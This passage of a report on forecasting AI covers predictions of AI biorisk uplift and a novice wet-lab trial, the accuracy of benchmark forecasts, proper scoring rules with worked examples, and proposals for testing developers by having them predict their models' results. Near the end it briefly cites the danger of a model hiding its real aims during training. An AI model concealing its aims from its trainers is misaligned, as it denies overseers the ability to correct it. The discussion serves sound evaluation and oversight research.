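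o3's passing the test doesn't imply that the risk of an epidemic rose to 1.5%. The participants gave that figure for an imagined world in which models improved much faster than they expected, and it presumably reflects everything else they would infer about such a world. They might also have decided, on seeing a model pass, that the test was less demanding than they had thought. They expected safeguards to reduce the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

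### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial to test whether beginners with a model's advice can do lab work by hand, which written questions can't show. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025, some of which ran without their biosecurity safeguards. The novices received all the materials but very little instruction. The main measure was the share who completed three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing AAV, a seemingly harmless virus that is technically demanding to make.

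Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives medians.

| Group | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
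| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Most respondents expected the language models to help a good deal, but the trial found no significant difference. The percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people without the models and four among 77 with them. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between forecast and result, because if the true success rate with the models had been 16%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. But a true rate of 10% would have produced so few about one time in nine, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

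The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents at random, this order held in more than three-quarters of the samples, but none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant.

The superforecasters' advantage also came mostly from their forecasts for novices without language models. The virologists expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone, which was far too high. Both sets of forecasters were similarly wrong about the effect of the models. The superforecasters' median forecast was 8 percentage points higher with the models than without, and the virologists' was 10 points higher. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected success to double, while the virologists expected it to increase by a third.

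These respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, even though o3 had passed the virology test between the two studies. The groups and the events differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may react less to a test result than their conditional forecasts imply.

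Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They probably relied too much on a single small trial, given how quickly the models were changing. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial with success rates of 25% with the models and 5% without them, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

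### Tournaments and panels since 2018

One of the first organised attempts to forecast AI results ran from December 2018 to December 2019. Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field, wrote 100 questions that they expected policymakers to find useful and collected 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that the community's average Brier score was 0.146. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, as *ForecastBench* (2024) notes. A forecaster who was 82% sure of every answer, and right 82% of the time, would average about 0.15.

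The figure is hard to compare with others because an average score depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) describes a later tournament in which the median human forecast averaged 0.07, but that could reflect better forecasters or easier questions. Many of the Metaculus questions were also still open when Mishra and colleagues reported the score, and a question such as "Will this happen by 2025?" can close early only if the answer is yes.

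More specific forecasts of benchmark scores followed, and they were much too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the actual score was far higher. Steinhardt adjusted his expectations, and in the next contest, for 2023, the results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The other forecasters' predictions were again too low.

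The Institute's 2022 tournament shows the same pattern. Participants forecast results on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four questions, domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% probability to the actual outcome for the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

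LEAP's recent forecasts look low as well. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much faster progress than the median expert did, predicting at least 60% for 2030.

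A commenter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points, so the jump is partly noise. The forecast for 2026 was still too low under the question's rules, which count the highest score on any version of the problem set.

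In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The year-end forecasts could now be right only if the record barely rose for more than seven months.

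The same panel's median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May figure, and the record had just doubled during a three-week survey.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

When forecasts of benchmark scores have been wrong, they have mostly been too low. But forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and some very good forecasters have also overestimated scores. Cotra came third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey even though she overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3's announcement.

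People have generally underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but their forecasts of its effects on the world show no clear pattern of error. They overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory with language models. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The same respondents underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

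The superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, and less success than the experts did in the laboratory trial. They were less accurate than the experts in the tournament but more accurate in the trial. A habit of predicting little change would explain both results, though two studies are too few to rule out that the superforecasters understood the trial better.

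Some of the apparent bias towards slow forecasts arises because people check them before their dates have passed. If someone predicts in 2025 that a capability will arrive in 2031, an earlier arrival would show that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2031 has passed. Of the 13 capabilities in the biorisk study, the one or two that arrived early made the headlines, and the others can't yet count in the forecasters' favour. Surveys that cover a fixed year, such as AI Digest's, are fairer evidence because every question can be scored once the year ends. Their errors were smaller and leaned less consistently in one direction.

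The choice of questions matters too, because organisers like to ask about new benchmarks that models still do badly on, where scores have the most room to rise. Results on different benchmarks also depend on the same few models. When a developer finds a better training method, scores on mathematics, coding and hacking tests all go up, so five low forecasts in one year may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress.

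How much the choice of respondents matters is less clear. AI Digest's survey attracted people who expected rapid progress, and they did well in a year of rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave lower forecasts, but on different benchmarks and for different dates. The AI Digest respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate, so recruiting only people with that view would not have fixed the errors. A standard correction would not have fixed them either, because adding ten points to every median would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

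## Scoring forecasts of benchmark thresholds

Forecasters can easily game the share of their 80% intervals that contain the result. A forecaster who knows nothing can reach the ideal four in five by answering "0% to 100%" on four questions and "0% to 1%" on the fifth. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a number, and a good one does not reward tricks like this.

### Rules that reward honesty

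Suppose a question asks whether a model will score at least 80% on a benchmark. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = −ln(probability of what happened)

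If the model reaches the threshold, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a log score of 1.20. If it falls short, the scores are 0.09 and 0.36. Lower is better for both, although some sites drop the minus sign from the log score so that higher is better. Some authors also add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score, so published figures that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

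Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Many rules that look sensible lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability given to the outcome. Someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six should say 17%, which earns 0.72 points on average. Saying 5% earns 0.80, so forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating.

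The Brier score doesn't have this problem. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states r, the expected score is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when r equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 30% therefore expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%.

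The expected log score is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its derivative with respect to r is (1 − p)/(1 − r) − p/r, which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the minimum is again at r = p.

### The price of a confident mistake

The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
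| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, whether or not the event occurs. This is a weakness for questions about rare and dangerous results, where a tenfold difference in probability may matter greatly. If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, but the expected log score by 0.014. Metaculus says it prefers log scores because it wants to forecast consequential events of this kind.

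Because the log score's penalty can be infinite, one careless 0% can outweigh a hundred good forecasts. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions a long-standing criticism that the log score has no upper limit and is very sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Capping the penalty is a worse solution. A US flu-forecasting challenge capped it at 10, which makes the rule improper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Once the penalty reaches the cap, a forecaster gains by rounding a tiny probability down to zero.

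For ordinary benchmark questions, the Brier score is probably the better default because no single answer can dominate the average. The log score, with a minimum allowed probability, suits questions where a confident "no" could do serious harm.

### Five thresholds on one benchmark

A single threshold question reveals little about what a forecaster expects, so an organiser can learn more by asking about several thresholds on the same benchmark and averaging the Brier scores. In the invented example below, two forecasters give their probabilities that the best score will reach each threshold, and the best score turns out to be 82%.

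| Threshold | Reached? | A's forecast | A's Brier score | B's forecast | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 80% | 0.0400 | 85% | 0.0225 |
| 60% | Yes | 55% | 0.2025 | 70% | 0.0900 |
| 70% | Yes | 30% | 0.4900 | 52% | 0.2304 |
| 80% | Yes | 12% | 0.7744 | 35% | 0.4225 |
| 90% | No | 3% | 0.0009 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.302** | | **0.158** |

B's forecasts score clearly better than A's. B also has the better mean log score, at 0.48 compared with 0.84 for A (lower is better). Neither forecaster expected a result as high as 82%, but B gave it a higher probability.

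The probabilities should fall as the threshold rises, since a model that scores 80% has also reached 70%. A forecaster who gives 30% for the 70% threshold and 40% for the 80% threshold has made a mistake, and would never score worse by swapping the two numbers. Organisers need to check for this themselves if their software scores each question as if it were independent, as Metaculus does for questions in a group.

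The sum of the Brier scores over ordered thresholds is called the ranked probability score. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an equivalent formula in terms of cumulative probabilities. A's score is 1.508 and B's is 0.788.

*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that the ranked probability score takes account of how far off a forecast was. Suppose two other forecasters both give a 20% chance to a result between 80% and 90%, and the result falls in that range. One puts the remaining 80% on the range from 70% to 80%, and the other puts it on results under 50%. If they state probabilities for each range, both get a log score of 1.61, because that score depends only on the probability given to the range where the result fell. The ranked probability score is 0.64 for the first and 2.56 for the second.

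How close a forecast is to the outcome can matter to the people who use it. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed on a day when 190 were needed. The first has an average of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets a slightly better log score because its wide spread makes 190 a little less implausible. But a hospital that prepared for each forecast's pessimistic case would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second. The second forecast was therefore more useful to the hospital, and it gets the better score when the score depends on distance from the outcome.

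### Picking the threshold after the result

On the 90% threshold alone, A's score of 0.0009 beats B's 0.0225, but only because A was more pessimistic on every threshold and 90% was the only one the model missed. Someone promoting A could still truthfully quote only that comparison, and might justify it by saying that the highest threshold matters most for safety. The organiser should therefore publish the thresholds and their weights before anyone knows the result.

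Choosing which results to examine after the fact causes a similar problem. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 results with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" with the same information added 2.5 to every prediction. The ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Among the highest 5% of results, however, the extremist's average miss was 1.16 and the ideal forecaster's was 1.35. People who examine only extreme events will therefore conclude that the extremist is the better forecaster.

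A list of benchmarks on which AI surprised everyone is selected by outcome. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance on each of 100 threshold questions, and models reach the threshold on 30 of them. A reviewer who examines only those 30 will find that the forecaster gave low odds every time and the event always happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping the questions by forecast instead. The reviewer would then examine all the questions with forecasts near 30% and find that models reached the threshold on about 30% of them, as good calibration requires.

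An organiser who cares most about one threshold can still give it more weight, provided the weight doesn't depend on the result. If a developer has promised extra safeguards at 80%, the organiser might announce in advance that the 80% question counts three times. A's weighted mean Brier score would then be 0.437 and B's 0.233. The rule is still proper because each question is scored separately and the weights are fixed.

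However, such weights may not make it easier to tell which forecast is better. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, statistical tests using weighted scores were no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests using ordinary scores. Equal weights are reasonable when no threshold has special consequences.

### Every possible threshold at once

Five thresholds leave gaps, so results of 82% and 89% would give A exactly the same score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) closes the gaps by summing the Brier score over every possible threshold:

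CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the result and F(x) is the stated probability that the result will be x or lower. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at or above the result and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for forecasts of a number, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

The CRPS is in the same units as the benchmark. The thresholds in the example are ten points apart, so multiplying the summed Brier scores by ten gives a rough CRPS of 15.1 points for A and 7.9 for B. This leaves out thresholds below 45% and above 95%, which probably contribute little.

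For someone who predicts a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is simply the size of the miss. A forecast of exactly 70% would score 12 points if the result were 82%. A forecaster who admits some uncertainty can do better. Waghmare and Ziegel give a second formula that makes this easy to calculate:

CRPS = average distance from the forecast values to the result − ½ × average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast

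Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 60%, 70% and 80%, and the result is 82%. The three values are 22, 12 and 2 points from the result, an average of 12. Two values drawn at random from the forecast (possibly the same one twice) are 8.9 points apart on average. Subtracting half of that, 4.4, from 12 gives a score of 7.6 points. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who was certain of 70% would have scored 12. If the result had been exactly 70%, the cautious forecaster would have scored 2.2 points and the certain one zero.

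The second formula is useful for forecasts from simulations, because the organiser can calculate the score from the simulated results without fitting a curve. As with separate thresholds, the organiser can give some parts of the scale more weight by multiplying the squared term in the integral by a weight fixed in advance.

### Forecasts stated as ranges

People often find it easier to state a range than a probability for every threshold. The ends of a range are quantiles. If a forecaster's 90th percentile is 75%, they believe there is a 90% chance that the result will be at or below 75%. The quantile score, which is the pinball loss that Zhang and colleagues used to fit their curves, measures how good such a statement was:

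quantile score = τ × (y − q) if the result is above q
quantile score = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the result is at or below q

Here q is the stated quantile, τ is its level (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and y is the result. If the result is 82%, a 90th percentile of 75% scores 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If the result is 68%, 7 points below the stated percentile, the score is 0.7. Results above the 90th percentile should be rare, so the rule penalizes them more heavily.

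Even with these unequal penalties, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 90th percentile they actually believe. Raising the stated 90th percentile by one point lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the result is above it and raises it by 0.1 if the result is below. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of a higher result is exactly 10%, which is what defines the 90th percentile.

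The interval score evaluates both ends of a range together, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside. In general the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the chance that the result will fall outside the interval. If the result is 82%, an interval of 45% to 75% scores 30 + 10 × 7 = 100, the same as the uninformative interval of 0% to 100%.

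Suppose A and B had also stated 80% intervals that matched their probabilities, 42% to 82% for A and 45% to 93% for B. Both intervals contain the result, so A wins by 40 to 48 because its interval is narrower. But one interval from each is too little information for a reliable comparison. The result is at the upper edge of A's interval, and if it had been 83%, A would have scored 50 and lost.

The weighted interval score uses the median as well, and can include several intervals. For a median m and K intervals, the formula is:

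weighted interval score = (½ × |y − m| + sum of α/2 × each interval score) / (K + ½)

With medians of 62% for A and 71% for B, the weighted interval scores are 9.3 and 6.9, so B again does better. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls this score the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology, and splits it into penalties for wide intervals, for predicting too low and for predicting too high. Reviewers of AI forecasts could use the same split to see whether a forecaster tends to predict too low or too high. With many evenly spaced intervals, the score approximates the CRPS.

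A can win under one proper rule and lose under another without either rule being faulty. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that all proper rules favour an ideal forecaster in the long run, but can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The organiser has to choose the rule in advance for the same reason they have to choose the thresholds in advance.

### Skill against a baseline

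A skill score allows for the difficulty of the questions by comparing the forecaster's score with that of a baseline forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / baseline's mean score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so B's skill against this baseline is 0.37 and A's is −0.21.

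Metaculus describes a baseline that treats every outcome as equally likely as fairly easy to beat. A forecast based on past progress is harder to beat. Suppose extending the trend in the benchmark's scores gives probabilities of 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 8% for the five thresholds. Measured against this forecast, which has a mean Brier score of 0.178, B's skill falls to 0.12. B still did better than the trend, but most of B's apparent skill came from information available to anyone with a list of past scores.

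Skill should be calculated from the mean scores over all questions, because skill on a single question can be very misleading. On the 90% threshold, the trend forecast scores 0.0064 and B scores 0.0225, which gives B a skill of −2.5. A few such results would dominate an average of separate skill scores.

Forecasters are harder to compare when they answer different questions, because some may have chosen easier ones. *EpiFlow* ranks forecasts by comparing every pair and taking the geometric mean of the ratios between their scores. For benchmark forecasts, each ratio should use only the questions that both forecasters answered.

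Calibration on its own is no proof of skill. Suppose models reach the threshold on 40 of 100 questions. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another says 70% on 40 questions, of which 28 come true, and 20% on the other 60, of which 12 come true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.18, because they can tell the likelier crossings from the less likely ones. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a general way to separate these effects:

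mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always stating the overall frequency (0.24 here), and discrimination is the improvement from telling the questions apart (0.06). A reviewer can use the formula to find out whether a forecaster scored poorly because of overconfidence, lack of information or difficult questions.

### Why penalising missed warnings distorts the forecasts

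Failing to foresee a dangerous capability usually costs more than a false alarm, so it is tempting to build that into the score. Suppose an organiser triples the Brier score whenever the model reaches the threshold. A forecaster who believes p and states r then expects a penalty of:

3p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

As r increases, the slope of this expression is −6p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r. Setting the slope to zero gives the best answer:

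r = 3p / (1 + 2p)

A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% minimizes the expected penalty by stating 0.9/1.6, or 56%. Honestly stating 30% would give an expected penalty of 0.504, while stating 56% reduces it to 0.394.

| True belief | Best probability to state |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% |

Lerch and colleagues show more generally that multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report becomes proportional to the weight times the true belief. Here the products are 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for Yes and 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 for No, so the best report for Yes is again 0.9/1.6, or about 56%. The log score gives the same result.

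If every forecaster exaggerated by this amount, a reader could correct for the exaggeration by dividing the stated odds by three. In practice, some forecasters will work out the best strategy while others say what they believe, so nobody can know what the group's median means.

A proper score can penalize missed warnings and false alarms unequally. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the elementary score, which depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below a chosen cut-off. If a missed warning is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 25%, where the expected penalties are equal (3 × 25% = 1 × 75%). A forecast below 25% then receives a three-point penalty if the model reaches the threshold, and a forecast above 25% receives a one-point penalty if it doesn't. Stating one's true belief always minimizes the expected penalty, but any other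 number on the same side of the cut-off does equally well, so forecasts of 26% and 90% receive the same score.

For most purposes it is simpler to score forecasts with an ordinary Brier or log score, and to consider that some errors do more harm than others when deciding how to act on the forecasts.

### Dates of crossing and missing answers

Asking when the best score will reach 80% is often more useful than asking whether it will do so by December. An organiser can split the question into several deadlines and score each one in the same way as a threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of crossing by the end of 2026, 60% by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2028. If a model crosses in mid-2027, the Brier scores for the three deadlines are 0.0625, 0.16 and 0.0225. With a deadline for every month, the sum of the Brier scores is a CRPS measured in months.

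A question about whether a model will reach a benchmark threshold by a deadline can close early only if the answer is Yes. The organiser should therefore wait until each question's deadline before publishing forecasters' scores on it. Otherwise, forecasters who gave high probabilities will look more accurate than they are.

Early answers also give forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities when they can update them and the organiser averages the scores over time. Suppose a threshold has a 10% chance of being crossed at the end of June and a 10% chance at the end of December, so the honest forecast in January is 20%. If a crossing in June closes the question, the forecast for the first half of the year determines the whole average. Otherwise it determines half, so an early Yes counts double. The weighted probabilities are 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.15 for Yes and 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 for No,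 so the forecast with the best expected score in the first half is 0.15/0.55, or 27%.

Metaculus prevents this by always averaging over the planned length of the question and, if the question resolves early, counting the remaining time as zero. This removes the reason to exaggerate, though forecasters sometimes complain that they were right and got a small score.

Some crossings won't have happened when the scoring has to end. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that several scores designed for such cases, including a version of the CRPS, have turned out to be improper. A version of the log score avoids this problem. If the crossing has happened, the score is the negative log of the probability the forecaster gave to that period. If it hasn't, the score is the negative log of the probability they gave to a later date. In the example above, a crossing in 2027 would score −ln(0.35) = 1.05. If no model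 had crossed the threshold by the end of 2027, the score would be −ln(0.40) = 0.92.

Metaculus doesn't score questions that it declares ambiguous or annuls. This too can distort forecasts, because developers may withhold alarming results. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model can pass a hacking test, and the developer publishes the score 50% of the time if the model can pass and 90% of the time if it can't. Passes then make up 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9), or 27%, of published results. A forecaster who wants a good score should say 27%, and a reader who takes this as the chance that the model can pass will underestimate the danger. Anyone who publishes forecasters' scores should also report how many questions went unanswered and why.

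Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, so forecasts of what would happen if a model gained a dangerous capability may go untested for years.

### Ten questions can amount to fewer than two tests

B scored better than A over five questions, but the same benchmark result resolved all five. A would have won with any result below 70%. At 65%, for example, the mean Brier scores would have been 0.070 for A and 0.106 for B. A gave a 30% chance to a result of 70% or more, so even if A's probabilities were exactly right, A would have lost to B 30% of the time. A single benchmark result is therefore not enough to determine which of them is the better forecaster.

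Using ten benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because one new training method can raise all the scores together. If each pair of questions has the same correlation ρ between the forecasters' differences in score, the questions are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5 the effective number is 1.8, and at 0.8 it is 1.2. Adding questions of the same kind soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, this limit is two, however many questions are added.

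Telling two good forecasters apart takes many questions. Suppose their Brier scores differ by 0.03 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. They would need to answer nearly 180 independent questions before the average difference was twice its standard error.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that the sum of a forecaster's log scores corresponds to the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes only if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two benchmark scores a 50% chance of passing 80%, and is certain that either both will pass or neither will. If both pass, the forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance, but their summed log score equals the score for a 25% forecast. An organiser who wants to reward forecasters for understanding how benchmark results are correlated has to ask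 for the probability that both will pass.

Metaculus usually gives questions less weight in a tournament if they are highly correlated with others. It says its tournament scoring is essentially proper only when there are enough independent questions. When there are few, a prize for first place rewards gambling, because a forecaster with extreme views on the pace of AI progress will finish near the top or the bottom.

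Bracher and colleagues note that the usual statistical test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension for several related series of forecasts. A cautious reviewer can instead average the scores within each year or generation of models and count each average as one independent result. By that count, a forecaster who did well on fifty benchmark questions in one year has succeeded once. Their record would be more convincing if it covered several years and included results that depend less on general progress, such as laboratory trials or tests of how models tend to behave.

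## Testing a developer by its predictions

Evaluators can use the same scoring rules to grade an AI developer. In Chan's prediction evaluation, a developer predicts its model's results on tests it has not run, and someone else grades the predictions.

### How the test would run

Chan imagines a licensing system in which developers need a regulator's approval before they release certain high-risk models. The developer submits its model along with the results of its own evaluations. The process then has five steps:

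1. The regulator builds a second set of tests in the same category as the developer's, with more varied inputs.
2. The developer's staff enter a monitored environment where they cannot run these tests.
3. The regulator gives them a detailed description of each test.
4. The staff predict whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

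If the second set of tests is too similar to the first, the staff can make good predictions just by relying on their earlier results. Chan suggests giving the model different tools, such as web search, because users will connect a released model to tools that the developer never tried. The regulator could also change the task. If the developer tested whether its model could help make certain chemical weapons, the regulator could ask about others.

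The regulator also has to decide how much information and what resources to give the staff. It could describe the tests only in general terms, hide some of them, or limit the staff's time, computing power or access to the model. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. Every developer would then fail, and the regulator would learn nothing from the results.

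The people who vouch for the model's safety should make the predictions themselves. If a company hired professional forecasters, it might get an excellent grade, but the grade would measure the forecasters' skill rather than how well the company's own staff understand the model.

If the developer predicts little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more evaluations or require closer monitoring after release. It could also block release, or even halt training, until the developer does well on another prediction evaluation. Chan thinks the response should depend on how much harm the model could cause, and he leaves open whether any of these measures would be appropriate in practice.

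### When 45 right answers out of 50 mean nothing

Suppose the regulator sets 50 yes/no tests. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will get 32 or more right about 3% of the time, and 31 or more about 6% of the time. A developer therefore needs 32 correct answers to beat coin-tossing at the usual 5% significance level. Many developers with some knowledge would fail to reach 32. One that predicts 60% of such tests correctly in the long run would reach it only a third of the time, and one that predicts 70% correctly would reach it 86% of the time.

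Coin-tossing is also a poor standard. If the model fails 90% of the tasks, anyone can get 45 out of 50 predictions right by answering "no" every time.

Asking for probabilities can show partial knowledge that yes/no answers miss. Suppose a developer gives eight of 50 tasks a 50% chance each of being solved and the other 42 a 2% chance each. The model then solves four of the eight and one of the 42. With yes/no answers, the developer would have got 45 tasks right whether it said "yes" or "no" to all eight, the same score as someone who knew nothing and said "no" to every task. With probabilities, its mean Brier score (lower is better) is 0.060, compared with 0.090 for a forecast of 10% on every task.

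Even the flat 10% forecast is too easy to beat, because anyone who reads the descriptions can see that some tasks are harder than others. Chan therefore suggests a control group of independent experts who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. Suppose these experts give a 25% chance to each of 16 tasks that look easier, including the developer's eight, and a 3% chance to each of the other 34. The model solves four of the 16 and one of the 34, so the experts score 0.079. About a third of the developer's advantage over the flat forecast came from information that any expert could have used.

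The developer still leads the outsiders by 0.020, but the standard error of that lead is about 0.015, so the lead could easily be luck. The regulator would need about 110 independent tasks of this kind for a lead this size to be twice its standard error. The regulator could get more information from each task by running the tests first and choosing a set in which the model succeeds about half the time, as long as it tells both groups that it has done so.

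Other baselines are cheaper than a panel of experts. If the tests have already been run on other models, the BenchPress method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos could supply the outside forecast. A language model that reads only the test descriptions, as in the study by Park and colleagues, could also supply it.

However, if a model is so predictable that the outsiders in the control group get nearly everything right, it should be enough for the developer to do about as well as they do. The developer has little room to do better, and requiring a clear lead would punish it for building a predictable model.

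### A ban on models that developers cannot predict

The stricter proposal, posted on an AI safety forum in June 2023, would ban powerful models unless developers could predict the models' next-token probabilities without running them. The government would supply a few hundred varied prompts, with new ones for each attempt.

For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", for example, the developer might predict that the model will give "unlocked" a 4% chance of coming next and "achieved" a 1.5% chance. The proposal set a limit on the average error in the logarithms of these probabilities. If the model actually gave "unlocked" an 8% chance, the error on that token would be ln(0.08/0.04), or 0.69.

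Developers could use other AI systems to help make their predictions only if they could predict those systems equally well. This rule would stop them from copying the behaviour of a similar model.

Nobody could pass such a test by guessing, and companies would have a strong reason to make their models more predictable and to study how they work. However, the proposal's author thought that passing it would probably take serious effort even for a language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. The author would have welcomed a long halt in the training of frontier models, but worried that even people who understood a model deeply might be unable to meet the standard.

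A test that every developer fails can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Requiring developers to pass it would in practice ban all powerful models, and people should debate it as a ban. The author had considered a milder test, closer to Chan's, in which developers would predict only which algorithm a model would write for a coding task, but thought it far too easy.

The author first said that passing the test was sufficient grounds for releasing a model, but dropped that claim within days, after a discussion with Hubinger. The proposal was meant to address the danger of a model hiding its real aims during training. By March 2024 the author had stopped believing in that danger and had withdrawn the whole proposal.

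### Whether success carries over

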